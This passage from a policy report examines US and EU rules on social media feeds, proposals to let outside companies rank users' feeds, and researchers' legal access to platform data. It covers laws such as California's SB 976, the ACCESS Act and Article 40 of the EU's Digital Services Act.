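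None of these cases concerned the ranking formula itself. A rule requiring Facebook to publish its point values would compel facts rather than opinions on political subjects, so it would avoid the main fault in AB 587. The state would still have to explain what users would gain from the numbers, and companies would probably argue that the formula is an editorial decision. South Carolina's audited reports, which must cover algorithms, may give courts their first chance to rule on a similar requirement.

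### Which drafting choices survived

| Law | Main rule | Court result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (2021) | No bans on candidates; ranking opt-out for all users | Judge blocked most of it; Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 | Injunction stayed in place when the case went back |
| Texas (2021) | No removal or demotion because of viewpoint | Judge blocked it; Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 | Injunction stayed in place when the case went back |
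| California AB 587 (2022) | Reports on hate speech, disinformation and similar subjects | Appeals court found the reports probably unconstitutional | State gave up those reports in a 2025 settlement |
| California SB 976 (2024) | Parental consent for minors' personalised feeds | Feed rule upheld so far; limits on notifications, hidden "like" counts and publication of user numbers blocked | Feed rule in force during appeal; age checks due in January |
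| New York SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Age check or parental consent for personalised feeds | Suit filed 23 November 2026 | Starts 25 January 2027 unless a court blocks it |
| Virginia SB 854 (2025) | One hour a day on each platform for under-16s | Blocked in February 2026 | Blocked; appeal argued in October |
| South Carolina design code (2026) | Reasonable care, protective defaults and audited reports | No injunction by summer 2026 | Took effect in February; challenge pending |

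SB 976's feed rule is the only one in the table that courts have declined to block. It depends on what data a feed uses, not what the posts are about, which helped California argue that it was regulating a technique. It leaves platforms free to remove or demote posts they dislike, so it avoids the fault the Supreme Court found in Texas's law in *Moody*. Parents can lift the restriction, and children can still search and see posts from accounts they follow without parental consent. The legislature also wrote the law's provisions to stand separately, so the courts could block four of them without blocking the rest.

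Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act shares several of these features, including the exemption for followed accounts. Its switch would restrict platforms less because users could keep the personalised feed. If the appeals court accepts Davila's view that such feeds are not speech, a switch for adults would also be easier to defend. No state has yet tested this with a rule as narrow as Thune's. Florida's opt-out for all users was part of a law designed to change how platforms treated political speech, and courts considered it in that context.

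The rulings in California's favour are still preliminary. Davila wrote that more evidence could show the provisions he left in force are unconstitutional, and the appeals court has so far rejected only a challenge to the feed rule as a whole. Age checks could also change the result from January 2027, because adults in California and New York will then have to prove their age to keep a feed that the states did not intend to restrict for adults.

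## What became of the plan to let outside companies rank the feed?

Neither Congress nor the European Union has required a large platform to let an outside company rank its feed. The main US bill, the ACCESS Act, has stalled in four successive Congresses, and the European Parliament rejected a similar rule for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Utah passed a law on moving users' data between services, but it exempts ranking systems and does not take effect until July 2027. Bluesky, a small rival to X, voluntarily lets anyone build a feed for its users.

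### The Stanford proposal

The group behind the proposal first met in January 2020, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. It set out to study antitrust law, but its members came to think that antitrust dealt with economic harm and that the greater danger was political. The report, published that November, compared the platforms' power over public debate to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us". Francis Fukuyama, who led the group, told ProMarket (2020), a University of Chicago publication, that by platforms he meant Facebook, Google and Twitter.

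Fukuyama said that people who approved when Twitter labelled Donald Trump's claims of a stolen election should still worry, because a later owner with different politics would hold the same power. He gave the example of a conservative media empire buying Twitter, which Elon Musk bought less than two years later.

The group considered other remedies and rejected them. Breaking up Facebook could take ten years, and one of the successor companies would probably become dominant, since people join the network their friends use. Americans were too divided to agree on a rule requiring balanced coverage. Fukuyama also doubted that users could usefully move their data between platforms, because the most valuable data are records of behaviour, and a "like" on Twitter has no exact equivalent on Facebook. Most of the laws legislators later proposed relied on letting users move their data.

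Middleware could take a heavy or a light form. In the heavy version, the platform would become a "dumb pipe" that stored posts and passed them to a company the user had chosen, which would rank them and design the screen. In the light version, the platform would still rank the posts, and the outside company would add labels such as "disputed". Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) found only one firm already doing something similar, NewsGuard, whose browser extension rates the credibility of more than 6,000 news and information sources.

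Fukuyama thought the market would not produce middleware on its own. Congress would have to make platforms open their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software exchange data with a service. It would probably also have to make platforms share advertising revenue, because too few users would pay for a filter. A new federal agency would set the technical terms and decide how to divide the money. Fukuyama hoped something like this might begin to take shape within four years. He said the group would have abandoned the plan if Trump had won the 2020 election, since a politicised agency would do whatever the president wanted. Trump returned to office in 2025, so the plan now faces that objection.

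By July 2021 the group had concluded that only the light version was politically feasible. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, argued that filtering out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement is expensive and should remain the platforms' job, while middleware should deal only with political material. This made the plan more realistic but gave up much of its purpose. The group had mainly objected to platforms' power to spread a post to millions of people or bury it, and a label added afterwards does not change which posts Facebook sends.

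### Masnick's protocols

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, had proposed a similar idea in 2019. In *Protocols, Not Platforms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he proposed that social networks should work like email, which runs on open standards, or protocols, that no company owns. A Gmail user can write to an Outlook user, read the messages in a different program, or leave Google without losing touch with anyone. A social network built this way would have many competing interfaces and filters for the same posts. Users could choose, for example, a filter from a civil liberties group or an interface made by the New York Times.

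The Stanford group wanted a law to open up the existing platforms, whereas Masnick hoped they would adopt protocols voluntarily, because moderation was costing them more each year and pleasing nobody. He acknowledged that Usenet, a network of discussion groups that ran on an open protocol, had lost out to centralised services like Reddit, partly because nobody made much money from running its servers. He also warned that most people do not want to adjust many settings or combine several apps.

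Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited the essay in December 2019 when he announced that Twitter would fund an independent team called Bluesky to develop an open standard for social media, as Masnick (2019) reported in *Reason* magazine.

### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller, the legal scholar who opposed liability for amplification, supported middleware. She thought the First Amendment ruled out most other plans because Congress cannot order platforms to delete lawful falsehoods or carry particular messages. Middleware would leave these choices to users. *Moody v. NetChoice* later weakened this advantage, since a platform that considers its selection of posts to be its own speech could object to letting someone else choose them.

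Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, named four problems that supporters had to solve first. One was whether an outside company could process a platform's enormous flow of posts quickly enough to compete. She was cautiously optimistic because Twitter was working on a model for this. Fukuyama did not know whether small firms could use artificial intelligence to filter posts. Language models that can read and classify posts have since become widely available, so this problem is probably the easiest of the four today.

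Payment was a harder problem, because a middleware company needs income but the platform sells the advertisements. Keller thought that either the business model or the division of advertising revenue would have to change, which is why the Stanford plan included compulsory revenue sharing.

Her third problem was the cost of judging content. Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators working in dozens of languages. Middleware companies could avoid each paying to translate the same Brazilian song or explain the same Kurdish slang by sharing a database of such facts, while still making their own decisions about ranking. But the facts are hard to separate from the judgments, and if the database came mostly from the big platforms, every filter might end up reflecting the platforms' opinions.

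An earlier project, the Internet Content Rating Association, planned in the early 2000s to let people choose outside organisations to filter the web for them. A parent might have used a church's list of sites to block, and someone else might have used Planned Parenthood's list to keep health information available. No organisations came forward to do the filtering, because the work was tedious and the scheme gave them no way to earn money from it.

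The fourth problem, friends' privacy, is the most difficult because solving it makes the service worse. A user can let a middleware company read her own posts, but her feed may also include family photographs that a cousin shared only with relatives. Fukuyama proposed that the company should not see private posts. Keller cited a study in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 posted publicly. Under Fukuyama's rule, the company would therefore miss the posts of about 84% of that user's friends. If the company could read everything, a user could hand her friends' data to a start-up, as happened in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Asking each friend for consent would protect them, but people would get constant requests from companies they had never heard of. The problem is much smaller on Twitter, where Keller put the share of private posts at about 13%.

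Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar at Yale, raised a further risk in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (2025), that one or two middleware companies could themselves become dominant. She argued that the law should make platforms give all outside companies the same access and forbid platforms from offering their own recommender, since they could otherwise favour their own ranking over their competitors'. Such a ban would protect competition better than the Stanford plan, but after *Moody* it looks very hard to defend in court. Singh accepted that the new market might consolidate anyway, but thought that even a temporary opening would bring innovation, as she believes it did after the antitrust cases against AT&T and Microsoft.

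### Would middleware reduce harmful content?

Three of the four commentaries that the *Journal of Democracy* published on the plan in 2021 argued that it would not curb toxic content and might increase it, since users who liked conspiracy theories could choose a filter that supplied more of them. Fukuyama agreed, saying at a conference that October that if middleware became profitable, a provider amplifying everything Trump said would inevitably appear (transcript in Hendrix 2021, *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*).

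He replied that the First Amendment protects false and hateful speech, so public policy cannot aim to remove it. He said policy should aim to stop a few companies from spreading such speech, or suppressing other speech, on an enormous scale. He hoped that conspiracy theories would then stay in a small corner of the internet. Masnick had similarly predicted that admirers of the broadcaster Alex Jones would still find him, while most popular filters would leave him out.

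The reply is convincing about what a government may do. The prediction is less certain, because it assumes that most people would choose filters that exclude such material. The argument also doesn't help people who make no choice. Maya, the 15-year-old in the earlier example, would have kept seeing videos about self-harm unless she or her parents picked another filter. The privacy advocate Nathalie Maréchal, one of the critics, preferred to limit the data that platforms can collect. Fukuyama answered that Facebook and Google already hold so much data that new limits might mainly hinder their competitors.

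Supporters took these objections into account. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024), to which both Fukuyama and Keller contributed, listed harassment, echo chambers and loss of privacy among the risks. It also concluded that success depended on the major platforms cooperating, which Fukuyama had thought they would do only if a law compelled them.

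### The ACCESS Act

Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced the Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching (ACCESS) Act in 2019, before the Stanford group existed. He has reintroduced it in each Congress since, always with Republican support. *Lawmakers Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Encourage Competition in Social Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2022) lists Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley among that year's sponsors. A House version was one of the six antitrust bills the House Judiciary Committee approved in 2021, but the full House did not vote on it.

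The *ACCESS Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would place three duties on platforms with more than 100 million monthly U.S. users. They would have to let users transfer their data to a competitor, and keep a connection open so that people on competing services could communicate with the platform's users. The third duty, which the bill calls "delegatability", comes closest to middleware. It would let a user appoint an outside agent to manage her "online interactions, content, and account settings" on the platform "on the same terms as a user".

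The bill never mentions ranking. An agent could do whatever the user could do herself, such as muting accounts, leaving groups or switching to a chronological feed where one exists. The bill gives the agent no greater access than the user has, so an agent could not reorder Facebook's own feed. It is less clear whether the agent could copy the posts she can see into its own app and rank them there. The word "content" might cover this, but a platform could argue that managing an account does not include rebuilding it elsewhere. The clause would achieve little on TikTok, where users cannot browse the whole pool of videos from which the app selects.

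The drafters answered some of Keller's questions. An agent would register with the FTC, protect the data it handled, and act in the user's interest. It could charge users a fee but could not use their data for its own commercial benefit. This probably rules out targeted advertising, leaving only the subscriptions that Fukuyama thought too few people would buy. The bill's position on friends' privacy seems to be the opposite of Fukuyama's. An agent with the same access as the user could read whatever her friends had shared with her, and the text does not require their consent.

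Registration also creates the risk that worried Fukuyama in 2020. The FTC would write the rules for removing agents that broke their duties, and a politicised commission could use those rules against filters it disliked. It would have to find a violation first, but one duty is to avoid "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user", which gives the FTC wide discretion.

Warner introduced the latest version of the ACCESS Act with Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on 7 May 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *As Big Tech Fights Antitrust Enforcement in the Courts*, 2025). BillTrack50's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025) lists its referral to committee that day and no later step.

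### The European amendment

The European Commission's draft of the DSA required very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to explain the main factors in their ranking. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, proposed in *Digital Services Act* (2021) that these platforms should also let users choose recommender systems from other companies "where available". Those companies would get fair access to the software features the platform used for its own ranking, along with data on performance and engagement. A platform could restrict their access only temporarily and for technical reasons. It would have to report the restriction within 24 hours to a board of regulators, which could overturn it by majority vote.

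This wording went further than the ACCESS Act because it would have required the platform to accept another company's ranking of the posts on its service. But it did not settle who would pay the outside companies or whether they could read friends' private posts. Existing EU data protection law would have restricted their access to those posts, which would have made their feeds less complete.

The European Parliament left the idea out of the position it adopted in January 2022. EUbusiness quoted Karolina Iwańska of Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that had campaigned for the change, as regretting that European media organisations had lost the chance to develop their own recommenders. EFF's *Fix What is Broken vs Break What Works* criticised the Parliament for also declining to require interoperability, the technical connections that let rival services exchange posts and contacts.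 The Parliament adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Its members had supported interoperability for social networks in a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act, but the final version requires it only for messaging services.

The DSA did give users a version of each feed that does not use profiling. Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon's co-founder, does not consider this a substitute for competing algorithms. In practice, such feeds show the latest or most popular posts. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz (2026) argued that users need a personalised feed that they control. She now hopes to secure competing algorithms through the Digital Markets Act and a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act.

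### Utah and Virginia

Utah's Digital Choice Act, enacted in March 2025, requires social media companies to let users transfer their data, including posts and contacts, to another service. Companies must also maintain an open connection through which services can keep sharing that data with the user's permission. The act was due to take effect in July 2026, but the legislature postponed it for a year.

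The act *passed*, as this report uses the word, but as a rule on interoperability. It expressly lets companies withhold their ranking systems. This exemption protects trade secrets and makes the act easier to defend in court, since a platform keeps full control of its own feed. As a result, the act can change how posts are ranked for a Utah resident only if she reads them on another service. A Virginia bill with a similar aim, which also covered AI, failed.

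### What developed without a mandate

Bluesky, which had separated from Twitter, introduced custom feeds in 2023. Anyone can run one. The operator's server receives the network's public posts and applies the operator's rule, such as "posts about birds, with photographs, newest first". When a user opens the feed, the server returns an ordered list of posts, which the Bluesky app fetches and displays. Users can place the feed beside Bluesky's own or make it the first one they see. Since 2024 outside groups have also been able to run labelling services, which mark posts so that users can hide them. Bluesky therefore offers both the heavy and the light version of the Stanford plan.

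Posts on Bluesky are public, so outside feeds do not raise the problem of friends' privacy. But Bluesky gives feed operators no share of advertising revenue, so most must rely on volunteers, donations or other income. Bluesky counted about 41 million accounts at the end of 2025, up from about 26 million a year earlier. That total includes people who signed up and left, and it does not measure how many of the rest read a feed made by an outsider. Facebook, by comparison, has more than 3 billion monthly users. Bluesky shows that outside ranking works technically, but it provides little evidence of whether most people would want it.

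Outsiders now have less access to the large platforms. In 2023 Twitter banned apps that competed with its own and ended most free use of its API. Block Party, a service that filtered harassment out of users' notifications, suspended its Twitter product that year. Services that rely on a platform's voluntary cooperation are vulnerable because a new owner can withdraw it.

Other developers have built tools without permission and risked a lawsuit. Keller cited Power Ventures, which combined a user's feeds from several networks on one screen until Facebook sued it under hacking laws and put it out of business. In 2021 Facebook threatened Louis Barclay, a British developer, over Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that emptied a user's feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page.

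Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version and sued Meta in May 2024 to establish his right to do so. His argument in *Zuckerman v. Meta* relied on a little-used part of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from lawsuits. That part protects anyone who provides people with the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. Monteiro (2026) points out that the legislators behind Section 230 expected users to make such decisions themselves, but the tools to do so "never materialized". In November 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, without ruling on his reading of the law. He could sue again once he had built it.

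A victory would have protected tools that remove posts, but it would not have forced Facebook to supply data to anyone. It therefore could not have led to a competing feed containing posts that Facebook had not already made available to the user.

### A newspaper ranks a feed

Suppose Rosa, who lives in Utah, has 328 Facebook friends, 54 of whom post publicly. She trusts her local newspaper and wants it to rank her feed, putting local news and friends' announcements at the top and political arguments at the bottom.

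Under the heavy version of the Stanford proposal, a user would select an outside company, such as a newspaper, in her settings, and Facebook would send it the posts for her feed. The newspaper would rank them and receive part of the advertising revenue. But it could not see private posts, so if her sister announced a pregnancy to friends only, the newspaper could not put that post at the top.

Under the ACCESS Act, the newspaper would register with the FTC and act as Rosa's agent. It could see her sister's announcement because Rosa can. It could mute the friends who quarrel most, though that would also hide their other posts. Facebook would still decide the order of the remaining posts, unless a court ruled that the newspaper could display them in its own app.

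From July 2027, Utah's law would let Rosa take her contacts and posts to a different service. If the newspaper ran a social network, it could rank everything there as it liked. Her Facebook feed would stay the same, and friends who had not joined the new service would probably be missing from the new feed.

On Bluesky the newspaper could publish a feed today without asking anybody, and Rosa could add it in a few seconds.

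| | Can the newspaper rank the posts? | Friends whose posts it could see | Who could pay it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, heavy version | Yes | The 54 who post publicly | Facebook, from advertising | Never enacted |
| ACCESS Act | Not on Facebook itself; possibly in its own app | All 328 | Rosa, by subscription | Stalled in committee |
| Utah's Digital Choice Act | Only on a service of its own | Those who join that service | Rosa or advertisers | Takes effect July 2027 |
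| Bluesky | Yes | Those who use Bluesky | Rosa or donors | Available now |

Rosa can get the ranking she wants on Bluesky, but probably few of her 328 friends are there. Most of them would have to open accounts before the newspaper could rank their announcements.

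## What became of researchers' access to platform data?

Since October 2025, university researchers in the European Union have had a legal right to apply for the largest platforms' non-public data, but no regulator had approved an application by mid-September 2026. The American bill with the same aim, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, was still in a Senate committee at last report, more than four years after its first draft. In 2025, Britain's government gained the power to create a similar scheme, but it had not used that power by September 2026. Meanwhile, platforms closed or restricted several of the main research tools they had offered to outsiders.

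### What the platforms offered and withdrew

In April 2018, a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica revelations, Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a new body, Social Science One. Its founders, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, wanted to keep the company from influencing the findings, so outside scholars would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would only supply the data. The company had some reason to be cautious, since a Cambridge University psychologist had built the quiz app behind the scandal. Facebook did not release the main dataset, which covered about 38 million shared web links, until February 2020.

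Persily resigned that year. According to Just Security's *Dawning Digital Data Access via New EU Law* (2022), he later argued that the law should require companies to share data and protect them from lawsuits for doing so. His case grew stronger in September 2021, when Facebook admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the numbers did not match a report the company had published the month before.

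An error like this can badly distort a study. Suppose the half of users who follow politics see ten false stories a year and the other half see two. The true average is six, but a researcher with data on only the first half would report ten, and would be unlikely to notice the mistake without other figures to compare.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University tried to avoid depending on Facebook's own numbers. Volunteers installed their browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook tried to stop the project before the 2020 election, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its public archive of advertisements. The company cited its privacy agreement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the agreement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

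Twitter had been more generous, letting approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month free of charge from early 2021. According to Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, that access ended in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading. Its replacement is open to approved academics and non-profit researchers but not to most news organisations. No American law required the companies to keep any of these arrangements.

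### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

In December 2021, Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and colleagues from both parties published a draft bill that would require platforms to share data with researchers, much as Persily proposed. Under the current version, a researcher would submit a proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American university science. If the NSF approved the project and the researcher, the platform would have to supply the data under privacy and security rules that the FTC would write.

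PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, an online bill summary, puts the threshold at 50 million monthly users in the United States. Platforms would not have to share private messages or biometric data such as face scans. Research would have to be non-commercial and in the public interest, and the agencies would review results before publication.

The bill would protect platforms that followed its rules from lawsuits over handing over the data, which addresses the fear that sharing would lead to another Cambridge Analytica. It would also protect researchers and journalists from lawsuits if they collected public information automatically or through accounts set up for research and met privacy conditions. Edelson and McCoy needed something like this protection for researchers, though their case would depend on whether an advertisement shown to one volunteer counts as public.

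The bill would also require platforms to publicly release an advertising library, statistics on content moderation, real-time data on viral posts and descriptions of their ranking algorithms, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). The real-time data would replace much of what CrowdTangle offered, and CrowdTangle's founder, Brandon Silverman, has endorsed the bill. The descriptions of algorithms could still omit details such as the point values that Facebook kept private in 2018. Companies might also challenge these requirements as compelled speech, as X did with California's reporting law.

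Coons formally introduced the bill in 2022. In May 2023 he offered it as an amendment to the STOP CSAM Act during a committee session, then withdrew it. The version he introduced the next month had one major change, according to Perrino (2023) in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. It would no longer remove Section 230 immunity from a platform that refused an approved request.

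The change separated the bill from the fight over Section 230, and Republicans John Cornyn and Mitt Romney joined Bill Cassidy in supporting it. The change also made it much less risky for a company to refuse, since losing the immunity would have exposed it to lawsuits unrelated to research. The bill still did not become law. Coons reintroduced it as S. 3292 on 1 December 2025, and U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) lists Cassidy as the only original cosponsor. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, where it had received no vote at last report.

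### How Article 40 works

The DSA gives researchers two separate rights in Article 40. Both apply only to very large online platforms and to equally large search engines.

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* gives the number of likes, comments or reposts as examples. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can apply directly to the company. Anyone can read public posts one at a time, but a study of an election may need millions of them, which requires either an API or permission to scrape (collect pages automatically).

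Article 40(4) covers data that outsiders cannot see, and here a national regulator decides. The process has five steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.
2. If the researcher applied at home, the home regulator sends on the application with an initial assessment, which does not bind the other regulator.
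3. The regulator in the platform's country decides, within 80 working days, whether to request the data on the researcher's behalf.
4. The platform receives the request with a deadline. It has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.
5. The researcher gets access under agreed conditions, and the regulator can withdraw it if they break those conditions.

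Applicants must meet seven conditions. They must work for a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the project, disclose who is funding it and be able to keep the data secure. They must show that they need the data they request for the period they request. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content, election interference or harm to minors, and they must promise to publish the results free of charge.

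The DSA became law in October 2022, but vetted access could not begin until the European Commission had written detailed rules. It adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect at the end of October. The rules set the 80-day limit, created the portal and required platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold.

Suppose a psychologist wants to know how often a video app shows self-harm videos to 15-year-olds who never searched for them. She could see from public data how many likes each video received, but not who had been shown it. Under Article 40(4) she could request the recommendation records of a sample of 15-year-olds, with names removed. She would have to explain why she needed, say, six months of records rather than three.

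She might also want the results of the company's own experiments, like the ranking tests in Frances Haugen's documents. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, researchers asked for access to such tests while the rules were being written. The seven conditions don't rule out requests for these results. But an applicant has to know or guess that a test exists before she can request its results, and Weller called the published catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial.

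### One of the first refusals

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described the rejection of their application for TikTok data. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. They suspected that paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok had given some candidates an unfair boost. They requested public posts that TikTok's research API had failed to supply, along with non-public material such as reported posts and internal moderation guidelines.

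They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator wanted more evidence of the team's independence and data security, a better justification for the data and time periods, and a clearer account of how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

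The fifth failure was that the team had not proved they were researchers. They worked full-time at universities, but their documents were not in English or Irish, the languages specified in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the case, then learned that only the Irish decision counted and that Irish law applied.

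Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so the refusal was not due to unfamiliarity with the subject. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for preparing the application like a bid for a research grant, when it was a request for a legal decision that a company could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

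That standard is reasonable for files that could identify people who reported a post or reveal how to evade moderation. It also favours large universities that have such staff. A refusal over the language problem did not protect anyone's privacy, so a request for a translation would have served the same purpose.

### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

Before the scheme opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator that they expected to submit 602 applications in the first 12 months, according to *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the opening. If the researchers had submitted their planned applications at an even pace, there would have been more than 300 by then.

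Researchers probably overstated their plans to apply, since answering a survey takes little effort and comparing five platforms requires five applications. The paperwork must also have discouraged people. The Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants only in February 2026, more than three months after the portal opened.

Approvals have been slower still. Around mid-2026 the law firm Matheson noted that the Irish regulator, responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, had not yet used its power to request data from a platform. In mid-September Weller said that no application for non-public data had succeeded anywhere. She added that regulators go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval, which suggests that the real wait is longer than the 80-day limit.

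The meaning of "data" is disputed too. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that neither the DSA nor the 2025 rules define the word, and that platforms take it to mean ready-made, anonymised and aggregated datasets. On that reading, the psychologist might learn that the app recommended two million self-harm videos to teenagers in a month, but not the order in which one teenager received them, which would show whether the feed had narrowed.

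While the rules were being drafted, platforms objected that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller answered that the same companies regularly sell data. Her answer works well for public posts, which X sells through its API, but less well for a record of everything a teenager has watched. The security conditions in Article 40 are meant for that kind of data, however.

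### The Commission's cases

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has pursued companies over access to public data, the simpler of the two rights. It opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's terms prohibited researchers from independently collecting public data and that its application process put needless obstacles in their way. The fine also covered misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive, according to Pingen (2026), *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

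The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as the law professor Steve Peers explains. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described X's fine as lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's other businesses. The order that X change its practices may matter more than the fine. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported that the company had six months to implement them. If X meets that deadline, researchers will get better access by January 2027, about three years after the investigation began.

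Musk, X and xAI Holdings each appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The US government has announced that it will join the challenge. One plea published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is that the Commission has read Article 40(12) too broadly and imposed duties on the scope and manner of access that the text does not contain. If the court accepts that plea, other platforms could also offer researchers less access.

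On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had also failed to give adequate access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the access procedures appeared burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies could respond before a final decision, which the Commission had apparently not issued by early December 2026.

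Meta settled another part of its case on 30 November 2026, when the Commission accepted its binding commitments to make it easier to report illegal posts and appeal against moderation decisions. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the Commission is still investigating the lack of an effective real-time tool for outsiders to monitor public debate and elections. CrowdTangle allowed much of that monitoring until Meta closed it.

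The obligations will soon cover other kinds of service. In August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that they have until the end of December 2026 to comply.

### Britain's unused power

Section 125 of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government set up a scheme for researchers who study online safety, but it doesn't require platforms to share anything until ministers write regulations. Boutopoulou, who led the drafting of an expert taskforce's report on the subject, says decisions remain on governance, funding, technical design and the scheme's relationship with platforms and researchers.

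The taskforce's final report, published on 9 September 2026, makes three recommendations, which Gardener (2026) summarises in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. The first is clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public posts. The second is a standard way for people to donate their own data, which they can already request from a platform. The third and most ambitious is an independent body, set up by law, that would accredit researchers, handle secure access and deal with the platforms for them.

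Such a body could have spared the Dutch team several difficulties, because accreditation and security checks would not start over with every application. It would take years to build, so the taskforce recommends improving scraping and donation first. Neither method could replace it, because scraping reaches only public posts and donated data depends on who volunteers. The psychologist might therefore get data mostly from families who already suspected a problem.

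### The American and European designs compared

| | Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (2025 bill) | DSA Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers the NSF accepts, for non-commercial projects in the public interest | Researchers at universities and similar bodies, inside or outside the EU, without commercial interests |
| Who decides | NSF, with privacy rules from the FTC | Regulator in the platform's EU home country, usually Ireland |
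| What they may study | Platforms' effects on society | Systemic risks in the EU |
| What data | Data the platform holds, except private messages and biometric data | Non-public data the project needs, unless the platform lacks it or proves a security or trade-secret problem |
| How long it takes | Depends largely on rules the agencies would write | 80 working days for a decision, then the platform's deadline |
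| Who pays | The bill sets no funding level | Universities prepare applications and regulators assess them; no dedicated fund |

The biggest difference is who judges the applications. The NSF spends much of its time assessing research proposals, so a well-designed study might have an easier start there than with a media regulator. But moving the decision to scientists would remove only some of the obstacles, because the privacy checks would remain and the Dutch team failed mostly on questions of security, evidence and publication.

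Because the NSF and the FTC are federal agencies, the American design is also exposed to the political pressure that Francis Fukuyama worried about with middleware. An administration that disliked research on disinformation could appoint people who would reject it. The European system is less exposed to any one government because the Irish regulator is independent, though a platform's home country still greatly influences what gets studied.

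The American bill would do more for people who cannot obtain vetted status. Its protection from lawsuits expressly covers journalists, while Article 40(12) mentions researchers, including those at non-profit bodies. A newspaper that set up test accounts to investigate a feed would have a clearer defence under the bill than under the DSA.

Both designs leave largely unsettled how vetting would be staffed and funded. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that national regulators have limited resources and that each poor application delays the others. If one official could process an application in two weeks, the 602 applications that researchers planned would occupy about 26 officials for a year. The NSF would face a similar burden, probably with more applicants, and S. 3292 does not specify how much money the agency would have for the work.

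## What did the European Union, Britain and China adopt?

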